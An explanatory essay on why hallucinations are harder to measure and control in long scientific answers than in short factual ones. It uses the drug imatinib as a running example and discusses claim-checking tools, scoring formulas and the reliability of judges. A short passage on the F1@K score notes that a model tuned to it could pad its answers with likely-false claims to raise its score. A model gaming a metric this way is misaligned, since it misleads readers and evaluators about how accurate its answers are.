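# Why hallucination is harder to control in long scientific answers than in short factual ones

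## Short answers, long answers and what it means to control errors

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state things that are false or that their evidence does not support. Researchers call this hallucination. It has become much less common on short factual questions, at least for models that can search the web. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 95.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking on SimpleQA, a test in which every question has one brief answer. Long scientific answers look much worse. The same study asked a range of models to answer open-ended questions drawn from research papers and to cite sources. It counted a claim as hallucinated if its source did not exist or did not support it. Even with web search, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated 29.6% of its claims and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking hallucinated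 52.6%.

Those figures come from different models, different questions and different standards of proof, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of length. Hallucination rates can also be low in long answers. Fan and colleagues reported that the GPT-5 family, without web search, had a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, a test that asks for long answers about well-documented topics.

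### How a model writes

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model may split "DEEPSEEK" into D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). At each step the model computes P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given all the earlier ones, including those in the question. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

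This loop does not look anything up, so unless a developer adds a search tool or a user pastes in documents, the model answers "closed-book", from what it absorbed in training. The loop also feeds the model its own earlier sentences, which matters more in a page of text than in a one-word reply. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations come from fitting a model to the patterns of language, not from producing text one word at a time, which people also do when they speak.

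### False, or unsupported?

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the meaning of the word hallucination has shifted. Researchers on machine translation first used it for output unrelated to the source text. In work on summaries, it came to mean any passage that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, many authors used it for fluent text that is factually wrong.

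An answer can be a hallucination in the older sense but not the newer one, or the reverse. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Olympics. Suppose a user supplies a document placing the 2024 Summer Games on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. A model that replies "Paris" is right about the world but contradicts its source. If a model whose training data stop in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games, its answer is out of date but consistent with those data. *HalluLens* counts only the Paris reply as a hallucination and would class the Tokyo reply under factuality instead.

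Definitions of hallucination also differ in whether they require an error to be confident or plausible. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which excludes an honest "I don't know". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. In its broad sense, the word covers both false and unsupported statements, so a hallucination rate means little without the definition used to measure it.

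### One drug, two questions

A short question about the leukaemia drug imatinib might be which enzyme it inhibits in chronic myeloid leukaemia. The answer is BCR-ABL, a tyrosine kinase, which is a type of enzyme that passes on signals by attaching phosphate to proteins. A long request might be to explain how imatinib works in this disease, what the evidence for it is and what its limits are. Fan and colleagues include a similar medical question, on how protein kinase inhibitors work against cancer, what they target and what that means for their use.

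A good reply to the long request would make roughly these claims:

1. Imatinib treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood-forming cells.
2. Nearly all patients carry an exchange of DNA between chromosomes 9 and 22.
3. The exchange fuses two genes, BCR and ABL1.
4. The fused gene codes for BCR-ABL, a kinase that stays switched on.
5. Imatinib binds in the pocket where the enzyme takes up ATP, the cell's energy carrier.
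6. Without ATP, the enzyme cannot send the signals that make leukaemia cells multiply.
7. Imatinib also inhibits another kinase, KIT.
8. A randomised trial called IRIS compared imatinib with interferon alfa plus cytarabine in newly diagnosed patients at an early stage of the disease.
9. After 18 months, the abnormal chromosome had become undetectable in about 76% of the imatinib group and about 15% of the comparison group.
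10. Most of the comparison group later switched to imatinib, which blurs any comparison of survival.
11. A mutation in BCR-ABL called T315I makes the disease resistant to the drug.
12. About half of the patients who stop imatinib after a deep, lasting response are still free of relapse two years later.

A claim here is the smallest statement that a checker can judge on its own. Papers often call it an "atomic fact" or "atomic claim". A research answer usually contains about a dozen claims. In a study by Fan and colleagues, two annotators extracted a little over 120 from ten answers.

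### Where the formats differ

Short questions take work to write because the writer must settle in advance what counts as an answer. For SimpleQA, described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) did not let question writers ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, since "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both acceptable answers. The writers had to specify which city or which company. Similarly, without the words "in chronic myeloid leukaemia", the imatinib question would have KIT as a defensible answer too. The long request rules out almost nothing. A model could respond with a page on side effects, or skip the trial and concentrate on the chemistry, so it can favour topics on which it is accurate or stray into ones on which it is not.

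That freedom cannot be the whole difference, though. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models for the same facts twice, once in separate questions and once in a single request for five facts together. For about three facts in four, a model was right both times or wrong both times. But almost every model scored higher on the separate questions, even though the combined request specified what to say. The models were small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest ones.

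A short answer also has only three possible outcomes, which Wei and colleagues label correct, incorrect and not attempted. Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate*, which shares its title with the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives SimpleQA abstention rates of 52% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 1% for o4-mini. A long answer is seldom all right or all wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FACTSCORE*, an early study of model-written biographies, that 40% of ChatGPT's individual sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The imatinib answer could be right about the enzyme, the chromosomes and the mutation but wrong about the trial.

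SimpleQA also has an answer key. Two people independently answered every question, and Wei and colleagues kept only those on which the two agreed; they estimate that about 3% of the resulting items are faulty. No such key exists for the long request, because many different answers would be good ones. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, give the example of two people who are asked which dishes use some ingredient. They can list entirely different dishes and both answer well. Checkers therefore usually split a long answer into claims and look for evidence on each, but the number of claims depends on the splitting method. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, ran three methods over the same medical answers and got averages of 28.6, 13.6 and 3.9 claims per answer.

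The last difference is that claims in a long answer depend on each other and on their qualifications, whereas a one-line reply such as "BCR-ABL" has neither to get wrong. The 76% response rate holds for newly diagnosed patients at an early stage. If the answer omits that condition, the number is still correct, but the sentence now implies the same rate for patients with advanced disease, which the trial never tested. Conditions can also be lost when an answer is checked. Huang and colleagues inspected 75 claims that one popular splitting method had extracted from three medical answers and found that 17 had lost a condition or modifier they needed. Hedges raise the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues insist that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are separate claims that a checker must not merge. Order can matter too, as Chen and colleagues point out, since an account of a process can be wrong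 even if every step in it is right.

### Measuring the errors

Suppose a model makes the twelve claims about imatinib but gets two wrong. It places the drug's binding site outside the ATP pocket and describes the IRIS comparison group as taking a placebo.

The answer's factual precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports, is 10 out of 12, or 83%. The answer-level error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one wrong claim, so this answer counts as a failure, just as it would with nine mistakes. Liu and colleagues define hallucination this way. Kalai and colleagues allow for the same rule in open-ended answers, but add that degrees of hallucination would be more natural.

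The two measures can give different results for the same models. In a chart that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in 2025, based on real ChatGPT traffic with browsing on, 12.7% of the older model o3's claims were incorrect, while 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The second figure in each pair counts only major errors and would be higher if it included minor ones.

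Coverage, also called recall, is the share of the points a good answer should make that the answer actually makes. If a specialist's list of essentials is the twelve points above, the flawed answer covers ten. Deleting the two false claims raises precision to 100% but leaves coverage unchanged. A model could also reach 100% precision by writing only that imatinib treats leukaemia, that it inhibits BCR-ABL and that resistance exists, which covers a quarter of the list. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score better on their own precision measure by writing less.

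Chen and colleagues combine the two concerns in one score, which falls when an answer omits a point and falls much further when it contradicts one. A point the answer makes earns 1, a partly correct one 0.5, a missing one 0 and a contradicted one −2, and each contradiction also counts double in the denominator. If we ignore their weights for importance, the imatinib answer with two false statements would score (10 − 4) / (10 + 4), or 0.43. If it left those two points out instead, it would score 10/12, or 0.83.

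Abstention includes both declining to answer and leaving out a point because the model is unsure of it. To abstain at the right moments, a model needs calibration, a match between its confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 75% confidence, three quarters of them are correct. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in their SimpleQA answers as a percentage, and found that the models consistently overstated it. A short answer needs only one confidence estimate, but a single estimate for the whole imatinib answer would be of little use, because a model might have excellent grounds for naming BCR-ABL and very poor grounds for the 76% figure.

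### What control covers

Controlling hallucination can mean any of four things. A developer can try to prevent errors by training the model differently or giving it sources to read. A detector can flag doubtful statements after the model has written them. The system can withhold doubtful statements, or it can correct them, for instance by searching for the trial report and replacing "placebo" with "interferon alfa plus cytarabine". Bang and colleagues note that abstention keeps out false content but adds no knowledge, whereas retrieving documents can add some.

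A model can easily withhold a short answer by replacing "BCR-ABL" with "I don't know". In the long answer, a person or program must first find the faulty claim among eleven others, and removing it can make other sentences hard to understand. Without the sentence that introduces the IRIS trial, for example, the later remark about patients switching refers to a comparison group the reader doesn't know about. Fan and colleagues also saw far more abstention on short questions than in long open-ended answers.

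A method can do one of these jobs well for only one kind of error. Kim and colleagues sorted wrong answers by whether rewording the question or changing the instructions or settings could produce the right answer, then re-tested 14 methods. The methods for fixing errors worked far better on the wrong answers that could be corrected this way. The detection methods flagged answers in which the model had already admitted uncertainty more often than they flagged confident mistakes, which give the reader no warning.

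### Five explanations

There are five possible explanations for why hallucination is harder to control in long scientific answers, and more than one could be true. The simplest is that a long answer makes more claims, which gives it more chances to include a wrong one. The second is error propagation, in which an early mistake makes later ones more likely because the model builds on its own text. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "facts exhaustion" for the third, in which a model runs out of facts it can state reliably about a topic and continues with less reliable ones. The fourth is that training and testing reward a full, confident answer over one that leaves out doubtful claims. The fifth is that scientific findings are often obscure, qualified by conditions and set out in detail only in the full text of papers.

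## How the claims in a long scientific answer are checked, and how far the checks can be trusted

A long answer has no answer key, so most automatic checkers grade it claim by claim. A language model splits the answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, searches for evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose the imatinib answer contains the sentence "It also inhibits KIT, and T315I makes the disease resistant to it." The first step splits this into two claims. The second replaces "it" with "imatinib" and "the disease" with "chronic myeloid leukaemia", and should also add that T315I is a mutation in BCR-ABL. The third looks up each claim with a search engine or in a fixed source such as Wikipedia. In the fourth, a model called an LLM judge reads the results and labels each claim supported or unsupported.

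### Splitting the answer

Splitting an answer into claims seems to work well on fairly simple text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misreported the answer, and 13 made no sense out of context. *VetScore* (2026), on veterinary questions, reports faults in 11 of 120 hand-checked splits, but correcting them changed the sample's average score by only 0.006. The MedScore study found a much higher rate of faults when one popular method split medical answers, so the choice of method matters a great deal.

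According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting a claim into parts improves verdicts when the checker has separate evidence for each part and labels the parts reliably. Otherwise, splitting can make no difference or do harm. Leaving claims whole can also lead to errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that some verdicts were wrong because the checker accepted statements with several parts after finding evidence for only some of them.

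Some claims can't be split into smaller facts without losing part of their meaning. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, give the example of a sentence saying that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation without learning whether one led to the other. Scientific explanations contain many such causal links. Confirming that a patient has the T315I mutation and that the patient's leukaemia resists imatinib does not establish that the mutation causes the resistance. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests one remedy, which is to check each small fact a second time alongside the full claim.

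### FActScore, SAFE and their successors

Later methods for checking long answers follow FActScore, which Min and colleagues developed in 2023 for their study of biographies. They first paid freelancers to check the biographies, at about $4 apiece because each contained 26 to 41 claims on average. They then automated the process. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split the text into claims, a retrieval program found passages in Wikipedia, and another model judged each claim true or false.

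FActScore assumes that whether the source supports a claim is not open to dispute, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia roughly meet these conditions. Min and colleagues warn that the method does not suit nuanced or debatable facts, or sources that often conflict. Much of science involves such facts or sources.

In the FActScore paper, the best automated estimates of factual precision came within 2 percentage points of the human ones. But these estimates are averages, so false alarms and misses can cancel out. Labelling every claim at random would have put InstructGPT's precision at 50%, not far from the human figure of 42.5%. One retrieval-based checker was further off, at 56.6%. A checker can therefore rank models sensibly and still be unreliable at identifying which sentences are wrong.

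SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) was introduced in 2024 to check answers in the LongFact test. It checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia, and adds a step that rewrites vague claims, for example by replacing "the film" with the film's name. It also filters out claims that it classes as irrelevant. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted too many claims, including statements such as "3.2 is a number". From one description of Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, it produced four overlapping claims, the first of which was that Longwood House is a place. Trivially true claims like these raise an answer's measured precision without making the answer more reliable.

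VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly confirm or refute, and keeps the times, places and other modifiers that a claim needs. Along with each sentence, the extracting model gets up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can resolve words like "it". Each claim is then used as a Google query, and a judge checks the claim against the titles and snippets of up to ten results. Three people compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's in 360 judgements, and preferred SAFE's in only 26. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 running the steps.

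Zhao and colleagues built a two-level evaluator for their study of answer length. It first checks each claim against a Wikipedia page. If the page does not support the claim, the evaluator rewrites the claim to stand alone and runs a single Google search. They tested it on 786 claims from biographies, using the majority verdict of three people as the standard.

| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
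|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 69.97% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.48% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues' evaluator | 89.31% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore did badly mainly because it consulted only one Wikipedia page per biography. A film's director, for example, may be named on the film's page but not on the actor's. SAFE ran five searches per claim by default, and Zhao and colleagues suspect the extra results mostly added duplicates and noise. Even the best of the three methods disagreed with people on about one claim in nine, even though biographies are among the easiest long texts to check.

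### A score that rewards length

Precision alone favours a model that writes very little, so SAFE and VeriScore report a measure called F1@K, which adds a rough stand-in for coverage. Let *n* be the number of claims in an answer and *S* the number that the evidence supports. Precision is P = S/n. Recall is R = S/K, up to a maximum of 1, where K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

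F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

If K is 20, an answer with ten claims, all correct, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 0.67. An answer with forty claims, eight of them wrong, has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.89. Even with twenty wrong claims, the second answer would score as high as the first.

As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(n + K), so adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being right is more than half the current score. For the ten-claim answer, that threshold is one in three. A model tuned to this measure could therefore raise its expected score by including some claims that are more likely false than true, which is undesirable in an account of a cancer drug.

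The score also depends on the choice of K. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 on LongFact with K = 64 but 66.4 with K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, at 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 at K = 64 because it wrote less. Song and colleagues set K at the median number of claims that the tested models produced, so a concise model's score can fall because the other models make more claims. They acknowledge that the measure favours longer outputs, which are not always better.

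Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, object that models' behaviour cannot show how much a good answer should contain. They instead retrieve documents about the question, extract facts from them, rate each fact for relevance and importance, and count how many the answer covers. GPT-4o-mini covered 42.6% of the facts on LongFact and 7.2% on LongForm, a more varied set of prompts. The six models they tested covered a larger share of the important facts than of the full list, which suggests that some of the missing facts are details a sensible writer would leave out.

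Experts can notice omissions that a checker would miss if it only looked up the claims on the page. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists assessed answers about their own papers. One answer described how engineers tested a microphone array before putting it into service. The expert called the answer accurate but incomplete because it left out the main test, which had produced most of the lessons. The expert also noticed that the answer got the order of events wrong, an error the system's developer had missed.

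### How a checker's mistakes add up

A checker can reject a correct claim, which is a false alarm, or pass a wrong one, which is a miss. Suppose 2% of a model's claims are wrong, and the checker has a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 20%. Out of 1,000 claims, it catches 16 of the 20 wrong ones but also rejects 98 of the 980 correct ones. It therefore reports an error rate of 11.4%, and 98 of the 114 errors it reports are false alarms.

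The distortion is worse for answer-level error rates. If false alarms are independent, a checker with a 10% false-alarm rate per claim would flag at least one claim in about 96% of perfect 30-claim answers (1 − 0.9³⁰), compared with 10% of perfect single-claim answers. To wrongly flag no more than 5% of perfect 30-claim answers, it would need a false-alarm rate below 0.2%. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, for example on topics that the web covers poorly, which would lower the 96% somewhat.

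If researchers know the two error rates, they can undo the distortion on average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Applied to errors in claims, it reads:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

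For the example, that gives (0.114 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 2%. But the false-alarm rate has to be estimated from a sample that people have labelled. An estimate of 11% instead of 10% would change the corrected error rate to 0.6%, and an estimate of 9% would change it to 3.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. Even a good correction fixes only the overall rate and doesn't identify which claims are wrong.

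### What makes scientific claims harder to check

The evidence for a scientific claim is often deep inside a paper, and a search engine's snippets may never show it. Song and colleagues examined 40 claims that VeriScore had labelled unsupported and found no direct contradiction of any of them. The snippets lacked part of the claim or the connection between its parts.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested checkers on research reports written by AI systems that search the web. SAFE recognised only 41% of the claims that the evidence supported, and VeriScore only 37%, so both had false-alarm rates of about 60%. The team's own checker reads the whole report for context, finds documents and then searches each one for answers to follow-up questions. Running on GPT-5, it recognised 92% of the supported claims. A false-alarm rate of 8% would still flag at least one claim in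 about nine in ten perfect 30-claim answers if the mistakes were independent. A version running on GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim, and a single report can contain hundreds of claims.

A good scientific answer also tends to rephrase its sources and combine material from different parts of them. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five automatic measures on 11 datasets and found them biased against heavily paraphrased text and text that draws on distant parts of a document. The measures also gave conflicting results and often inaccurate estimates of a system's overall quality.

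A claim can match the paper it cites even though later work has overturned that paper, so Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues check claims against the wider literature. Someone checking the imatinib answer would also need to know whether a later follow-up of the IRIS trial had replaced the 18-month figures.

A judge that overlooks the conditions attached to a claim can wrongly accept or reject it. It might accept the 76% response rate for all patients, or reject it because a study of advanced disease found a lower one. *CompareDR* (2026), a method for evaluating research reports, instructs its judge to preserve "scales, qualifiers and experiment conditions" and says that figures for different ranges need not conflict. It labels partly supported claims separately and does not count failure to obtain a source as an error in the report. Fan and colleagues' judge for HALLUHARD can likewise open full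 papers instead of relying on snippets.

### Disagreement among people

Correcting a checker's mistakes requires trustworthy human labels, which are hard to get for scientific claims. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) introduced SciFactCheck, a benchmark in which models write 200-word paragraphs on scientific concepts. To test their automatic measures, they took 958 claims from paragraphs by GPT-4o-mini and Perplexity's Sonar on 50 concepts in five fields, from engineering to the arts and humanities. Two volunteers per field, each with at least a bachelor's degree in it, decided whether each claim was worth checking scientifically and, if so, whether a survey paper and a set of web snippets supported it.

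The study reports agreement as Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance. If two people agree on a share *a* of the items, and chance alone would make them agree on a share *c*, then κ = (a − c) / (1 − c). A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators agreed 72% of the time on whether the evidence supported a claim, with a κ of 0.30, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 60% agreement. They agreed 77% of the time on whether a claim was worth checking, with a κ of 0.29.

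Those figures are low compared with other studies. A version of κ for three annotators was 0.77 in Zhao and colleagues' biography test and 0.73 in Song and colleagues' study of more general text. Agreement also varied widely by field. For support, κ was 0.57 in the life sciences but 0.06 in the arts and humanities, where annotators still agreed on 73% of the claims. As Abu Ahmad and colleagues point out, κ can understate agreement when one label dominates, so 0.06 may exaggerate the disagreement.

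Annotators agreed that the claim "Micropores are less than 2 nanometers in size" was worth checking. They disagreed about whether to check the claim that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" antibacterial coatings for medical implants, which does not say what the coatings are superior to. They also disagreed about the claim that climate-induced migration can create fertile ground for conflict. One annotator took "conflict" to mean any kind of conflict, and the other found the claim too vague to verify. Claims like these are common in scientific prose. A checker can drop them, which makes a vague answer look better than it is, or search for evidence and probably mark them unsupported.

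Abu Ahmad and colleagues then compared two automatic measures with the human verdicts. VeriScore had a κ of 0.27, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore that here relied on the survey papers alone, had a κ of 0.05. VeriScore thus agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but the annotators had read the snippets that VeriScore found, which probably helped its result. The snippets were also not always good evidence. For the arts and humanities, VeriScore drew on Facebook more often than any other site.

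Checking whether a cited paper exists is much easier. In the same study, the results of looking up titles and identifiers in Crossref, a database of publications, matched a person's verdict for 104 of 115 citations.

Expert checking is less reliable than one might expect. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims from research reports in their own fields, and hid among them 143 claims already known to be true or false. The specialists judged 60.8% of these correctly. Because 120 of the hidden claims contained planted errors, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%.

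The specialists did far better when they audited the verdicts and evidence of AI checkers. Over three further rounds, with a stronger checker each time, their accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. They abandoned a correct answer for a wrong AI verdict on only 2.8% of the claims. The resulting benchmark is probably among the best sets of labels for long scientific text, but labelling its 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert time. The labels also went through several rounds of AI-assisted revision, including one with the team's own GPT-5 checker, and Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that such revisions can bias a benchmark towards the checkers involved.

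### Models as judges of science

The *ReFACT* test avoids ambiguous labels by planting the errors. Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2026) built it from well-rated answers on AskScience, a moderated science forum on Reddit. A model either negated a statement or swapped a term, for example changing "your DNA" to "your RNA" in a sentence about copying errors when cells replicate. People kept only the changes that were false but plausible, which left 1,001 altered answers.

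GPT-4o correctly identified whether an answer contained an error 67% of the time when shown one answer at a time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was 60% when it was shown the original and altered versions side by side. It located negated statements in 66% of cases and swapped terms in 47%. When told exactly where the swapped term was, it restored the original in 28% of cases, although the scoring required an exact match, so reasonable synonyms got no credit. Wang and colleagues also analysed the mistakes of seven openly available models and found that 61% of the wrongly marked passages were unrelated to the error. The models often marked a prominent technical term instead.

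The newest model in that test dates from early 2025, and none of the models could search. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a current model can do when given full papers, and the GPT-5 checker in *DeepFact* is clearly much stronger than the models tested. But the results are relevant to the many published studies that used GPT-4o or a weaker model as the judge, particularly if the judge relied on its own knowledge.

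### Is the gap partly an artefact?

Some of the difference in error rates between short and long answers probably comes from how errors are measured. A short answer only has to match an answer key, but each claim in a long answer has to be supported by search results, and it counts against the model if the search finds nothing useful. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, the evidence supported 176, contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided. The error rate is 2.8% if only contradicted claims count as errors, and 45% if undecided claims also count, as they do in VeriScore.

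The choice of evidence can greatly change the scores given to biographies. On one list of 183 people, freelancers put ChatGPT's precision at 58% in 2023. With the same names, Zhao and colleagues' evaluator gave GPT-4o more than 90%, and Jafari and colleagues' method gave GPT-4o-mini 13%. Differences between the models cannot explain so large a gap. Jafari and colleagues retrieved documents for each question as a whole, not for each claim, so a true statement missing from those documents counted as unsupported.

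Checking errors are a bigger problem in scientific answers. If SAFE rejected supported claims as often as it did in *DeepFact*, it would mark nearly 60% of the claims in a research report as unsupported even if all of them were supported. A model could therefore be equally reliable in short and long answers but appear much less reliable in the long ones.

But the case has limits, because people find many real errors when they check by hand. After the audits in *DeepFact*, 27% of the naturally occurring claims in the test set were still unsupported, though the researchers had deliberately sampled important and risky ones. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity's search-based system and found that Wikipedia directly contradicted 13. In SciFactCheck's manual check of 115 citations, about 80 referred to papers that did not exist, so better searching could not have found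 them. The citations came from two small models.

A steady rate of checker mistakes also cannot produce a trend. In the worked example, the measured error rate equals 10% plus 0.7 times the true rate, so a real difference between two answers shrinks by 30% and a difference of zero stays at zero. Zhao and colleagues used one checker throughout and found lower precision in longer answers. False alarms could explain this only if they became more frequent as the answers grew. That is possible, since a long answer may include obscure facts that are true but hard to find online. But obscurity would not explain why the models tested by ul Islam and colleagues did worse when asked for five facts together than when asked for the same five separately.

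A judge also makes a long answer look more accurate than it is when it misses a swapped technical term or accepts a finding stated without its conditions.

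## The view that long answers only contain more claims

The simplest of the five explanations is that long answers go wrong more often only because they make more claims, each about as reliable as a reply to a short question. A model that names BCR-ABL when asked which enzyme imatinib inhibits would also name it correctly in an essay on the drug. But the essay makes eleven other claims, and any of them could be wrong. OpenAI's December 2025 announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, uses this reasoning to explain why error rates are much lower per claim than per response.

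The view needs no special mechanism, which counts in its favour. It also makes predictions precise enough to compare with published figures.

### How errors add up

Suppose an answer makes *n* claims and each has a probability *e* of being wrong. The expected number of wrong claims is *ne*. With 30 claims and a 2% error rate, that is an average of 0.6 wrong claims per answer. This holds even if some errors tend to occur together, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

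The chance of at least one error does depend on how the errors are related. In the simplest case they are independent, so a mistake in one claim makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. Each claim is right with probability 1 − e, so all of them are right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, and

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If an answer makes 30 claims and the error rate is 2% per claim, the chance that every claim is right, (1 − e)ⁿ, is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. About 45% of such answers therefore contain at least one error, even though 98% of the claims are right. The table shows this share for other combinations of claim count and error rate.

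| Error rate per claim | 1 claim | 12 claims | 30 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17% | 0.17% | 2% | 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 1% | 11% | 26% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 22% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 5% | 46% | 79% | 99% |

Developers can also use the formula to calculate the error rate per claim that a target requires. If they want 95% of answers to be free of errors, the rate can be at most 1 − 0.95^(1/n). That is 5% for a single claim and about 0.17% for 30 claims, which is 29 times stricter. A model with a 2% error rate per claim already meets the target on single-claim answers, but its developer would have to eliminate more than nine in ten of its errors to meet it on 30-claim answers. On this view, hallucination is harder to control in long answers because the same target requires a much lower error rate per claim.

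When the error rate per claim, *e*, is small, the chance that an answer with *n* claims contains an error depends almost entirely on the product *ne*, so 12 claims at 5% are about as likely to include an error as 30 claims at 2%. GPT-5-thinking with search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, leaving 4.9% without a correct answer. If it also got 4.9% of the claims in long answers wrong, about 45% of its 12-claim answers would contain an error.

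However, making more claims does not by itself change the share that are wrong, which stays at *e*. Fan and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.5, with web search, hallucinated about 30% of its claims, which would be between three and four in a 12-claim answer. The number of claims can't explain a rate that high. The cause must be something that affects individual claims, which could be harder questions, a stricter standard of proof, lower reliability when the model writes at length, or something else.

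### When errors cluster

Independence between errors is a strong assumption. If a model wrongly states that the IRIS comparison group took a placebo, it will probably also misdescribe the patients who switched from that group to imatinib. A model with little information about a rare disease may also make several mistakes in one answer about it and none in its next answer, about a common disease.

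Fewer answers contain an error when errors are clustered than when they are independent. Suppose a model still writes 30 claims per answer and gets 2% of all its claims wrong, but every error falls in the one answer in ten that deals with an obscure topic. In those answers, 20% of the claims are wrong. Nearly all the answers on obscure topics then contain an error and no other answers do, so 10% of answers contain an error instead of 45%. Each flawed answer has about six wrong claims, compared with 1.3 if errors are independent. Milder clustering has much less effect. If the error rate is 0.5% on half the topics and 3.5% on the other half, 40% of answers contain an error.

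If each answer contains 30 claims and an average of 2% of claims are wrong, the share of answers with at least one error could be anywhere from 2% to 60%. It would be 2% if every flawed answer were wrong in all 30 claims, and 60% if no answer contained more than one error.

Differences in reliability between claims in the same answer have a small effect in the opposite direction. Suppose 28 of the 30 claims each have a 0.5% chance of being wrong, while the other two, perhaps the response rate in the IRIS trial and the relapse rate after stopping treatment, each have a 23% chance. The average is still 2%, but if the errors are independent, about 48% of answers contain at least one error.

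These patterns require different methods of control. If errors cluster in answers on obscure topics, a system could remove most of them by declining to answer, much as it would with a short question. If two risky figures account for most of the errors, checking only those figures would catch about three quarters of the errors. Control is hardest when every claim carries the same small risk, as the simple formula assumes.

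### Comparing the formula with OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published error rates at both levels. Its 2025 chart for GPT-5, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, also gives the average number of correct claims per response. Dividing that number by the share of claims that were correct gives the approximate total number of claims. For gpt-5-thinking, 7.2 correct claims at 95.5% accuracy implies about 7.5 claims per response. The table compares the formula's predictions from these totals with OpenAI's measurements.

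| Model | Wrong claims | Claims per response | Responses with any error, predicted | Responses with a major error, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

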